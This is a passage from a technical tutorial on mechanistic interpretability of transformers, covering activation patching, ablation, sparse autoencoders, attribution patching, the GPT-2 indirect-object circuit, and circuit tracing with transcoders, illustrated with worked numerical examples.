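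*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) defines the effect of a part z for a given input x as m(x) − m(x | do(z = z′)), where m is the measure and z′ is the replacement value.

Researchers usually measure the effect as a change in the *logit difference*, the gap between the scores a transformer gives two candidate tokens. These scores, called logits, are nearly a linear function of the final residual stream, so a part that adds a fixed amount to the stream changes the logit difference by about the same amount whatever the other parts do. The change in probability depends on the starting point. With only two candidate answers, adding 2 to the logit difference raises the chance of the right answer from 27% to 73% if the difference was −1, but only from 98.2% to 99.8% if it was 4. However, a patch that simply damages a run whose answer is "Paris" improves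 the logit difference by lowering the score for "Paris", so Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking each score separately.

The choice of inputs limits what the experiment can find. Parts that represent the sentence's language have much the same activations for the Colosseum and Louvre sentences, so patching them has almost no effect. Patching between the Colosseum sentence and an Italian version of it would reveal those parts, but not the ones that represent the landmark. Similarly, regression can't estimate the effect of a variable that never varies in the data.

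*Ablation* replaces an activation with a value meant to remove its information, usually zero or the average over some set of inputs. The choice of value can matter a great deal. Suppose a head's activation h is 11 for the Colosseum and 9 for the Louvre, and the logit difference is 2(h − 10).

| Replacement in the Colosseum run | h | Logit difference | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 2 | 0 |
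| Zero | 0 | −20 | −22 |
| Mean | 10 | 0 | −2 |
| Value from the Louvre run | 9 | −2 | −4 |

Zero ablation has by far the largest effect because it also removes the constant 10, which later parts rely on but which is unrelated to the landmark. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) places all these replacements on one scale of doses, where 1 is the untouched activation, 0 is the midpoint between the two inputs and −1 is a full swap. In the example, mean ablation is at 0 and zero ablation is at −10, far outside the range the two inputs produce. A researcher who uses zero ablation on many prompts therefore gives each one a different dose without choosing it.

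### Choosing the units

Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that dividing a network into its neurons, attention heads or layers works poorly. Many neurons and heads respond to several unrelated things, and a layer is too coarse. If one neuron responds to both landmarks and French text, patching it changes the signal for both, so the effect can't be attributed to either alone.

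A feature can be any direction in activation space, so it need not line up with a single neuron. To patch one direction, a researcher changes the activation only along that direction. Suppose two neurons have activations (3, 1) in one run and (1, 5) in another, and the feature is the direction (0.6, 0.8). Its value is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6 in the first run and 4.6 in the second. The patch adds 2 × (0.6, 0.8) to the first run's activations, which gives (4.2, 2.6). This raises the feature's value to 4.6 and leaves everything at right angles to it unchanged. Patching a larger subspace works the same way with several directions at once.

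There are infinitely many directions to try, so researchers need a way to propose some. *Sparse autoencoders* are small networks that learn to rewrite an activation list a as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. They compute

f = max(0, Wa + b) and â = Vf + c

Here f lists how strongly each feature is active, each column of V is one feature's direction, and â is the reconstruction of a. Training chooses W, b, V and c to minimize the average of

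‖a − â‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₖ)

The squared error is smallest when the reconstruction is accurate, and the penalty pushes most of the f's to zero. Each column of V must have length 1, since otherwise training could make the penalty tiny by shrinking the f's and lengthening the columns to compensate. The penalty also shrinks features that should be active. For example, if a single feature with a true strength of 2 accounts for the activation and λ is 0.5, the objective is smallest at f = 1.75.

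This objective does not involve the model's output, so Mueller and colleagues class sparse autoencoders as correlational. They describe patterns in the activations, and only an intervention can show that a pattern affects the output. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) describes such a test, which sets features to 0 before reconstructing the activations and running the rest of the model. The feature circuits tested had faithfulness scores from 0.07 to 3.48, where 1 means that the circuit performs like the whole model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists known problems with sparse autoencoders, including features that never activate, concepts that split over several features, and features that change when training starts from a different random seed.

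### Why a probe is not enough

A *probe* is a small model, often a linear or logistic regression, trained to predict a concept from a network's activations. The linear readouts of forces and ellipses from the orbit transformers were probes. Like all probes, they were limited because a network may not use the information its activations contain.

Suppose a network has two internal units, h₁ = x₁ and h₂ = x₂, and outputs y = 3h₁. A probe can predict x₂ perfectly from h₂, yet changing h₂ never changes y. Like the teacher's regression of study hours on grades, the probe can predict a cause from one of its effects, but it doesn't show what that effect goes on to cause.

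Combining a probe with an intervention can give the wrong answer. If x₁ and x₂ are yes-or-no variables that agree in 90% of the inputs, a probe on h₁ predicts x₂ with 90% accuracy, and patching h₁ changes the output. A researcher could conclude that the network relies on x₂ when it relies only on x₁. Mueller and colleagues raise the same worry about a model that refuses a request, where the cause inside the model may be a concept of toxicity or just the mention of a demographic group that often appears in toxic text. Testing the model on inputs that have one of these features but not the other can help show which one it relies on.

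### Restoring a part or corrupting it

Researchers usually call one input in a pair *clean* and the other *corrupted*. They can test whether a part of the network is necessary for a behaviour by corrupting it in the clean run and seeing whether the behaviour breaks, or test whether it is sufficient by restoring it in the corrupted run and seeing whether the behaviour returns. The two tests can give opposite results for the same part.

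Suppose the output y is either max(a, b) or min(a, b), where a and b are both 1 in the clean run and both 0 in the corrupted run. With either function, y also falls from 1 to 0.

| Output | Corrupt a in the clean run | Restore a in the corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| max(a, b) | max(0, 1) = 1, no effect | max(1, 0) = 1, full effect |
| min(a, b) | min(0, 1) = 0, full effect | min(1, 0) = 0, no effect |

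Patching b gives the same results. With max, either part is enough, so corrupting one at a time makes both look useless. With min, both parts are necessary, so restoring one at a time makes both look useless. If y = a + b, both tests find an effect of 1. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) makes the general claim that corrupting finds all the parts of "and" gates and sums, while restoring finds all the parts of "or" gates and sums.

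A linear regression would hide the difference. If the four combinations of a and b are equally common, regressing y on a and b gives each a coefficient of ½ for both functions, halfway between the two patching results, and only the intercept differs.

The effect of restoring a part also depends on its position in the network. Heimersheim and Nanda describe an imaginary model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words. Corrupting the head's output, the neuron's output or either word breaks the behaviour. When parts are restored one at a time, only the neuron brings the behaviour back, because its clean value already contains everything the earlier parts contributed. A single successful restoration may therefore reveal only the last step of the computation.

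### Direct and indirect effects

Social scientists and epidemiologists met a version of this problem long before anyone patched a transformer. *Mediation analysis* divides the effect of a cause X on an outcome Y into an indirect part, which passes through a mediator M, and a direct part, which does not. In a linear model, let M = αX + noise and Y = γX + βM + noise. One more unit of X adds γ to Y directly and αβ through M, so

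total effect = γ + αβ

In the earlier linear world, all three coefficients are 1, so the total effect is 2. Two regressions with the right controls are enough to estimate the direct and indirect effects. The indirect effect doesn't depend on the starting value of X, so restoring M and corrupting M would give the same number.

Now let y = x + m + xm, with m = x. Moving x from 0 to 1 changes y from 0 to 3. Setting x and m separately gives four outputs:

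| | m = 0 | m = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | 0 | 1 |
| x = 1 | 1 | 3 |

The direct effect is 1, the change when x moves to 1 and m stays at 0. The indirect effect is also 1, the change when x stays at 0 and m moves to the value it would have if x were 1. These add up to 2, but the total effect is 3. The remaining 1 comes from the *interaction* xm, which needs both changes, so arithmetic alone does not assign it to either route.

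The two patching tests treat the interaction differently. Restoring m in the x = 0 run gives an effect of 1, but corrupting m in the x = 1 run lowers y from 3 to 1, an effect of 2. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that corrupting always measures the indirect effect plus the interaction. Pearl calls the effect of 1 the "natural indirect effect", whereas Vaidyanathan and colleagues use that name for the effect of 2 and call the effect of 1 the "pure indirect effect". In the max and min examples, with a as the mediator, the interactions are −1 and +1.

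In undisturbed runs, m always equals x, so a regression on x and m cannot divide the effect between them. A researcher with access to the network can set x = 1 and m = 0, but the result then describes the network in a state that no input would produce.

The number of parts the researcher changes at once also matters. Suppose every experiment starts from the x = 0 run and patches either x, with m following, or m alone. The function y = x + m + x² then fits all the results as well as the true one does, even though it has no interaction between x and m. The researcher can tell the two functions apart only by setting both x and m independently. At x = 1 and m = 0, for example, the true function gives 1 and the rival gives 2. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, prove that one-at-a-time patching cannot rule out such rivals whenever the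 connection between the two parts is linear. In their 185 experiments on GPT-2 small and two newer models, no interaction within the set of functions they considered was completely invisible to one-at-a-time patching. But in 171 of the 185, the interaction they predicted from the connection was more than ten times as visible, in mean square, when they patched both parts together as when they patched one at a time.

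Interactions can easily arise in transformers because the residual stream carries information around every part. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that the interaction is zero when the later computation is linear, and that otherwise it tends to grow as the change of input alters both the part and the rest of the stream more. In the example, moving x only from 0 to 0.5 changes y by 1.25, and the interaction's share of that change falls from a third to a fifth. The two tests therefore agree more closely when the inputs are similar. In GPT-2 small, when the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, restoring and corrupting ranked the heads almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.996. For prompts that differed more, the correlation was about 0.5, and in larger models it was as low as 0.10.

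### Paths and gradients

Patching a part changes the input of every later part that depends on it. If head A affects the output, ordinary patching can't distinguish a direct effect from one that passes through head B. *Path patching*, which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced, lets a change reach only a chosen destination. To test the path from A to B, the researcher:

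1. saves the activations from both inputs;
2. recomputes B on the clean input, but with A's contribution taken from the other input;
3. puts B's new output into the clean run and recomputes everything after B.

In the linear case, this would mean adding 1 to X in the equation for M but not in the equation for Y. Y then rises by 1, which is the indirect effect. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) turned the idea into a general formalism for claims about which paths matter. The number of complete paths from input to output grows exponentially with the number of layers, so researchers more often test *edges*, which are connections between two parts.

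Automated circuit discovery applies this test systematically. One well-known algorithm, ACDC, works backwards from the output and patches each edge in turn. If patching an edge changes the output by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC deletes that edge. The edges that remain form the circuit. Each test requires at least one run of the model, and even GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, has about 10,000 edges according to *Beyond Patching* (2026). *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) calls the method too slow for large networks.

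*Attribution patching* replaces all these runs with one formula:

estimated effect = (a′ − a) · (gradient of the measure with respect to a)

Here a is the activation in the run being changed and a′ is its replacement. One backward pass gives the gradients for every part of the network, so the calculation takes only a few passes. The gradient serves as a regression coefficient, and the estimate would be exact if the network were linear.

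For the one-unit network y = 3 · max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) with x₂ = 0.5, moving x₁ from 0 to 1 raises y from 0 to 1.5. The gradient at x₁ = 0 is 0, so the formula predicts no effect. Moving x₁ back from 1 to 0 lowers y by 1.5, but the gradient at x₁ = 1 is 3, so the formula predicts a fall of 3, twice the true size. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found similar overestimates in practice. The estimates were about twice as large as the true effects, and comparing them with real patching gave an R² of only 0.27.

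One remedy is to average the gradient at several points between the two inputs. In the example, the gradient is 0 for the first half and 3 for the second, so the average is 1.5, the correct value. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) explains that this variant is meant for parts that the simple formula would rank too low because their gradient is close to zero on the clean input. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) instead adds a term for curvature. If y = x² and x moves from 1 to 3, the gradient alone predicts a change of 4, and the curvature term adds the missing 4. But the kinked unit has zero curvature at both ends, so the correction would leave both of the unit's errors unchanged. Whichever estimate researchers use to draw up a shortlist, the shortlist is small enough for them to patch each part exactly.

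### The indirect-object circuit

The best-known product of these methods is a 2022 circuit in GPT-2 small, a model with 144 attention heads in 12 layers. Vaidyanathan and colleagues describe it as the most common benchmark for methods that locate a behaviour inside a network, and researchers were still running experiments on it in 2026. If a sentence starts with Mary and John going to the store and continues "John gave a drink to", the model usually predicts "Mary", the indirect object. Wang and colleagues made many such sentences from 15 templates. The logit of the right name exceeded that of the wrong one by 3.56 on average, and was higher in 99.3% of cases.

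For their ablations, they used the same templates with three different names, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, Alice gave a drink to". Averaging a head's activations over these prompts preserves the information that the sentence contains names and a verb, but removes the information that one name occurs twice. They then used path patching to work backwards from the output, looking for the heads that affected it directly, then for the heads that affected those, and so on. In the order in which the model computes, the main steps are:

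1. At the second "John", *duplicate-token heads* put most of their weight on the first "John" and record its position. *Previous-token heads* and *induction heads* together do the same job by another route.
2. *S-inhibition heads* copy this information to the end of the sentence, where it reduces the weight that later heads put on "John".
3. *Name-mover heads* put most of their weight on the remaining name, "Mary", and raise its score.

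Two *negative name-mover heads* lower the score of the right name. The circuit has 26 heads in all, including some backup heads. When Wang and colleagues mean-ablated every head outside the circuit, the logit difference was about 3.10, or 87% of the full model's.

The circuit also led to a successful prediction. If the model finds the answer by detecting repetition, then repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. With an extra sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model scored "John" above "Mary" in 23.4% of cases, compared with 0.7% without it. An extra sentence about John did not increase the errors, so the added length was not the cause. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of this test without the circuit.

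Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads by accident. When they ablated all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads made up for the loss, as in the max example, but here in a real network. They identified eight backup heads and then added a stricter test called *completeness*, which requires the circuit and the full model to perform alike after any set of heads is removed from both. The circuit passed for random sets and for whole classes of heads, but a search for the worst sets found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. Faithfulness alone would not have exposed the problem. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, closer than the 26-head circuit's 0.46, although the smaller circuit was plainly less complete.

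### What later experiments changed

The 87% depends heavily on how Wang and colleagues measured it. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) varied whether to ablate heads or edges, whether to replace their activations with mean values or values from another prompt, and whether to ablate at every token position or only at those outside the circuit. The scores ranged from below 0% to above 100%. The version that best matched the original hypothesis ablated edges at specific positions and had a median score well above 100%, meaning that the circuit outperformed the full model.

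The result also depends on whether we average before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 89%, but averaging the percentages for the two prompts, 75% and 200%, gives 138%. Miller and colleagues also found wide variation between prompts, so the average can be near 100% even when the circuit does far better or worse than the model on many prompts.

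Some researchers conclude that a set of prompts doesn't define a circuit until the ablation is also specified. In one tiny transformer compiled from a known program, one edge carries only the positions of the tokens. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the edge belongs in the circuit. Patching from another prompt supplies the same positions, so the edge can be left out. Both results are correct answers to different questions, much as regressions with and without a mediator estimate different effects.

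Vaidyanathan and colleagues used restoring and corrupting to explain why some heads are hard to find. Restoring the name mover 9.9 (head 9 in layer 9) had an effect of 2.575, the largest of any head. Corrupting it had an effect of only 0.294, which is the sum of the restoring effect and an interaction of −2.281. The other name movers and most of the similar backup heads also had negative interactions. The duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads showed the reverse pattern, and restoring them did almost nothing because they only help if later heads also have clean inputs. All nine of these heads ranked in the top 26 by the effect of corrupting, but only one did by the effect of restoring.

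Interactions between groups of heads are just as large. Corrupting the 26 heads of the circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but corrupting all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Corrupting the heads outside the circuit lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was also corrupted. Their effect therefore has no single value, unlike the effect of a variable in a linear regression without interaction terms.

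These results also complicate the account of backup heads. Corrupting three of the four backup heads that most resemble name movers had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were working. Other backup heads did respond when the name movers were ablated. The effect of corrupting head 10.2 rose from 0.05 to 0.31, and head 11.2 went from harming performance to helping it.

Wang and colleagues described the backup heads as taking over when the name movers fail. Ahmad and colleagues argue that parts like these respond to the upstream signal in every run rather than switching on after a failure. Suppose a head adds 4 to the logit difference, and a later part always subtracts half of what that head adds. Ablating the head lowers the difference by 2 instead of 4. The later part seems to have repaired half the damage only because it no longer has anything to subtract.

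The test removed the signal in steps. A part that switches on should stay at its resting level and then rise, while a standing response should follow a straight line. Seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach in the indirect-object circuit fitted a line, and all seven opposed the signal. In a true-or-false task on four larger models, lines fitted to three doses predicted the response at other doses with an R² between 0.65 and 0.91. This is good evidence against a sudden switch for those parts, though three of the ten heads remain unexplained.

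At least one link in the circuit is close to additive. Kadu and colleagues tested whether changing an S-inhibition head alters a name mover's effect on the output. They ran all four combinations of the two heads' original and replacement outputs, as in the table for y = x + m + xm. In the median run, changing the S-inhibition head altered the name mover's effect by only 2.62% of its typical size. They call the finding exploratory, although a replication on 24 new prompts met their criteria for size in all eight templates. S-inhibition heads work mainly by changing the name mover's output, which the test holds fixed, so the result doesn't contradict that connection. It shows that once the name mover's output is fixed, the two heads' effects on the logit difference nearly add up, as they would in a linear model.

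The circuit is now a poor test for AI agents that do interpretability research. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) quotes an answer in which GPT-5 described the circuit's main types of head and listed individual heads by number. An agent that appears to discover the circuit may therefore be repeating its training data.

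## Tracing one output through a locally linear replacement model

Patching measures how far a network's output moves when one part changes, but it doesn't show how the parts add up to the output. In a linear regression, each prediction is a sum with one term per input variable, so it is easy to see what each variable contributes. *Circuit tracing* rewrites a network's computation in much the same form, for one input at a time.

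### One unit's coefficients

Consider the unit relu(2a + b − 1), where relu replaces negative numbers with zero. At a = b = 1, a contributes 2, b contributes 1 and the constant contributes −1, so the output is 2. At a = 0 and b = 0.5, the sum is −0.5, so the unit outputs zero. Its local coefficients are then zero because small changes in a or b have no effect, although raising a to 1 would give an output of 1.5.

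The coefficients 2 and 1 are exact only where 2a + b is at least 1. If the four combinations of a and b are equally common, the best-fitting linear regression is 1.5a + 0.5b − 0.25. The table compares this regression with the local formula, 2a + b − 1.

| a | b | True output | Regression | Local formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | −1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.25 | 1 |
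| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.75 | 2 |

The regression is off by 0.25 on every input. The local formula is exact for three of the inputs and off by 1 for the fourth, which lies outside the region where the formula applies.

A network that contains only such units is linear within any region of inputs where the same units are on. But a language model's exact local coefficients would be hard to interpret, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Transformers also contain operations that aren't linear in any region. Attention weights depend on the text, and *normalization* divides the residual stream by a measure of its overall size.

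### Building the replacement model

The best-known method for getting around these obstacles comes from the AI company Anthropic. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replaced a transformer's blocks of non-linear units, called MLP blocks, with a *transcoder*. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a list of activations as a few features. A transcoder instead takes the input to an MLP block and predicts the block's output, again using only a few active features. In the cross-layer version, each feature takes its input at one layer and can add to the output of that layer's block and every later one:

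f⁽ˡ⁾ = JumpReLU(E⁽ˡ⁾x⁽ˡ⁾)

ŷ⁽ˡ⁾ = D⁽¹→ˡ⁾f⁽¹⁾ + … + D⁽ˡ→ˡ⁾f⁽ˡ⁾

Here x⁽ˡ⁾ is the residual stream at layer l, f⁽ˡ⁾ lists the features' activations, and ŷ⁽ˡ⁾ is the prediction of the block's true output, y⁽ˡ⁾. Training sets the tables E and D. JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it is above a threshold and otherwise replaces it with zero.

Training minimizes the squared error ‖ŷ⁽ˡ⁾ − y⁽ˡ⁾‖², summed over layers, plus a penalty of λ · tanh(c · ‖d‖ · f) for each feature, where d is the vector of the feature's outgoing weights and λ and c are constants. Because tanh levels off at 1, the penalty barely grows once a feature is strong, so it shrinks strong features much less than a penalty proportional to f would.

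Ameisen and colleagues trained transcoders with up to 10 million features for a small 18-layer model, and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from October 2024. The largest transcoder for the small model averaged 88 active features per token, with a reconstruction error of about 11.5%, while the largest for Haiku averaged 235, with an error of about 21.7%.

With its largest transcoder in place of the MLP blocks, the small model gave the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded easy prompts by using only those that the original model completed correctly with less than 80% confidence. Errors also build up because each layer's transcoder receives input that earlier replacements have already distorted.

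To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a *local replacement model*. They make three changes for that prompt:

1. They fix every attention weight at its value in the original model.
2. They do the same for the numbers that normalization divides by.
3. At each layer and token position, they add an error term equal to the difference between the true output of the MLP block and the transcoder's prediction.

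The local replacement model has exactly the same output as the original model because it includes error terms that correct for the transcoder's mistakes, so the match is not evidence that the transcoder is good. Adding a regression's residuals back to its predictions also reproduces the data exactly, however bad the regression is. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that the match holds only for the given input, because the error terms are specific to it.

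### Edges, error nodes and pruning

With attention and normalization fixed, the only non-linear step left is each feature's own threshold. The value of a feature before its threshold is a sum of contributions from earlier features, the tokens and the error terms. An *attribution graph* shows these contributions. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the scores of likely next tokens. The edge from a source s to a target t has the weight

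A(s → t) = f(s) · w(s → t)

where f(s) is the source's activation and w(s → t) adds up every linear route from s to t, through the residual stream and the fixed attention heads.

Suppose a "Texas" feature has activation 3 at the position of "Dallas". An attention head gives that position a weight of 0.5, and a later "say Austin" feature multiplies what the head copies by 1.2. The edge from "Texas" to "say Austin" is then 3 × 0.5 × 1.2 = 1.8. If a "capital" feature contributes 1 and an error node contributes −0.3, the value of "say Austin" before its threshold is 2.5. In a regression, the edge corresponds to the term βX for one case, and w, which is 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6 here, corresponds to β.

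*Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) had already used transcoders to make this kind of sum possible in GPT-2 small, on tasks including the indirect-object task. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extended the approach to a Gemma 3 model that takes images as well as text.

Even a short prompt can give a graph with millions of edges, so researchers prune it. They take the absolute value of each edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its edges, and a node's influence on the output is the total strength of all paths between them. If feature A supplies 60% of feature B's input, B supplies 50% of the output's, and A supplies another 10% of the output's directly, then A's influence is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.4. With N for the table of rescaled edges, the influence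 of every node on every other is

N + N² + N³ + … = (I − N)⁻¹ − I

Ameisen and colleagues keep the nodes responsible for roughly 80% of the influence on the output, then prune the edges. Together, these steps typically remove nine in ten nodes and leave about one in 500 edges. Influence is calculated from absolute values, so it can differ from the size of the net effect. For example, contributions of +5 and −5 to the same node cancel out, but both count as highly influential.

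### From Dallas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might work out the state first and then the capital, or it might have memorized a similar sentence. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used an attribution graph to find out which. They labelled each feature by examining texts that activated it, then grouped related features by hand.

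In the graph, "Dallas" features raise "Texas" features, and "capital" features raise "say a capital" features. "Texas" and "say a capital" both raise "say Austin", which raises the score of the token "Austin". Other paths bypass the Texas step, so Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the two-step inference operates alongside a shortcut.

The graph describes the replacement model rather than Haiku, so the researchers tested it by intervening on Haiku itself. They fixed the labels and groups in advance, then set one group at a time to a negative multiple of its usual activation. Inhibiting "Dallas" lowered "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "say a capital", and Haiku named other state capitals. Inhibiting "capital" lowered "say a capital" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "Texas". When they inhibited "say a capital", Haiku's completions were no longer capitals.

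They then traced the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" to find features for California. On the Dallas prompt, they inhibited the Texas features and activated the California ones, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". This is stronger evidence than the inhibition results because damaging a model can produce many wrong answers, but the graph predicted this particular one. Similar swaps worked for other places, though some that weren't US states needed stronger activation.

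Only some of the measured effects test the graph. The intervention holds everything before a chosen layer at its altered value, so effects on features before that layer automatically agree with the graph's direct edges. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the final output. The inhibitions also set features to negative values. Feature activations are normally zero or positive, so this puts the model in a state that no prompt would produce, much as zero ablation can.

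### How often the graphs help

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are successes, and even in those, the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model computes.

Fixing the attention weights is one major cause of failure, because the graph then doesn't explain them. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally", but doesn't show that a head attended to it because "Aunt" came just before. On a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter next to 1945, but doesn't show how the model picked that option. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added explanations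 of attention weights to the graphs. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* instead looks for the signals that cause a head to attend to a position, and needs only one run of the model and no transcoder.

Error nodes are another problem, because nothing in the graph explains where their values come from. For example, Haiku refused a request for password-stealing software that a user had disguised with scrambled spelling. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show what led to the refusal. A newer transcoder, *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), reduces the problem only modestly. With separate transcoders at each layer, 57.7% of the influence on the output starts from the prompt's tokens. The newer transcoder raises this to 61.7%, and the other 38.3% starts from error nodes.

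The graphs also omit inactive features, because their local coefficients are zero, like those of relu(2a + b − 1) when it is off. In Haiku, features for familiar names suppress "can't answer" features. If Haiku makes up facts about an unfamiliar person, it may be because the "can't answer" features failed to activate, but a standard graph doesn't include them. Ameisen and colleagues therefore compare two prompts, such as one about Michael Jordan and one about the invented "Michael Batkin", and examine every feature that is active on at least one of them.

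Even for active features, the graph can misstate the effect of a change. Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the measured effect of ablating the first. When they made the same changes in the local replacement model and the original model, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The differences grew considerably over further layers, especially in the size of the effects, so a single edge is better supported than a long chain of edges.

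Cross-layer transcoders shorten the chains. In one comparison, the average path had 2.3 steps, against 3.7 with separate transcoders at each layer. For an analogy about Copenhagen, the separate transcoders produced a path of seven successive Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version merged into features at layer 1. The merged version is easier to read, but if the original model goes through seven steps, the graph misrepresents how it works.

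### Tracing through neurons

Transcoders also take a lot of compute to train. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training one for Gemma 2 9B, a mid-sized open model, would take about 3,800 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this training by tracing circuits through the model's own neurons, which also requires no error nodes.

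Earlier comparisons suggested that circuits built from neurons were much larger than those built from sparse autoencoder features. Arora and colleagues found that this was partly because researchers had used the MLP block's output, which mixes all its neurons together. Using the neurons' activations before this mixing made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A better way of scoring neurons removed the remaining difference in size.

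The scoring method, *relevance patching*, multiplies the change in a neuron's activation by a gradient, as attribution patching does, but holds parts of the non-linear operations constant when calculating the gradient. Many newer models use the function x · σ(x) instead of relu, where σ(x) rises smoothly from 0 to 1. At x = 2, σ(x) is 0.88 and the output is 1.76. Holding σ(x) constant gives a coefficient of 0.88, which accounts for the whole output, since 0.88 × 2 = 1.76. But the true slope at that point is 1.09, so raising x slightly has a larger effect than the coefficient suggests. A coefficient that correctly divides up an output can thus be wrong about the effect of a small intervention, whereas in a linear regression the same coefficient gives both an input's contribution to the output and the effect of changing that input.

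Attributing a product to its factors requires a further convention. If activations of 2 and 3 are multiplied to give 6, multiplying each activation by its gradient also gives 6, so the two contributions add up to 12 instead of 6. Relevance patching halves the gradients, so each activation contributes 3 and the total is correct. The equal split is still a choice, as it is for any interaction.

Arora and colleagues tested the method on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. For example, the model should pick "are" after "The parents". With only about 200 neurons active and the rest set to their average values, the model performed almost as it normally does. Setting only those 200 or so neurons to their averages removed almost all of its preference for the right verb.

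They also repeated the Dallas case on the chat version of Llama. The trace found 257 important neurons, from which they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups like those in Haiku. Scaling the neurons' activations up or down changed the top answer for every group except "state", and suppressing the "Texas" group produced capitals of other states. The match between the two models is striking, but the researchers already knew which groups Lindsey and colleagues had found when they chose the 23 neurons. In a broader test of 50 questions about state capitals, scaling a single "say a capital" neuron could change the top answer from the capital to the state for most questions.

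### Networks with few connections

Another option is to train a simpler network from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

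They then gave the models 20 simple tasks with two possible answers. For each task, they looked for the smallest set of nodes that could still do the task with every other node fixed at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that were equally good at predicting code. Ablating a circuit's nodes severely harmed performance on its task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

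One circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 edges, closes a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron is positive for both kinds of opening quote, and another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening quote and copies the second neuron's value, which determines the closing quote.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough. Two open brackets give an average of 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.05 over 40, which is less than the 0.1 from a single bracket over 10. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did, as did dense models of similar ability. Unmatched brackets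 in an earlier comment also caused errors, as the circuit implied. Because this explanation predicts errors on new inputs, it is much more useful than one that only fits the input it came from.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar ability. At a given size, making a model sparser makes its circuits simpler but its predictions worse. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had not managed to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. They doubt that such models will ever match the most capable ones.

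They also tried to explain dense models with sparse ones, by training a sparse model together with *bridges* that translate between the two models' activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for quote type and translated that change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to output the other kind of quote. A similar test on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

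*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, a far larger share than in dense models. Explaining weights this way is closer to reading a regression table, although the same weight can still have different roles in different circuits.

### A new set of coefficients for every input

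Unlike a regression, which uses the same coefficients for every case, an attribution graph has a new set for each prompt. In the invented Texas example, the head gives "Dallas" an attention weight of 0.5, so w is 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6. If the head gives "Dallas" a weight of 0.1 in another sentence, w falls to 0.12, although the network's parameters haven't changed.

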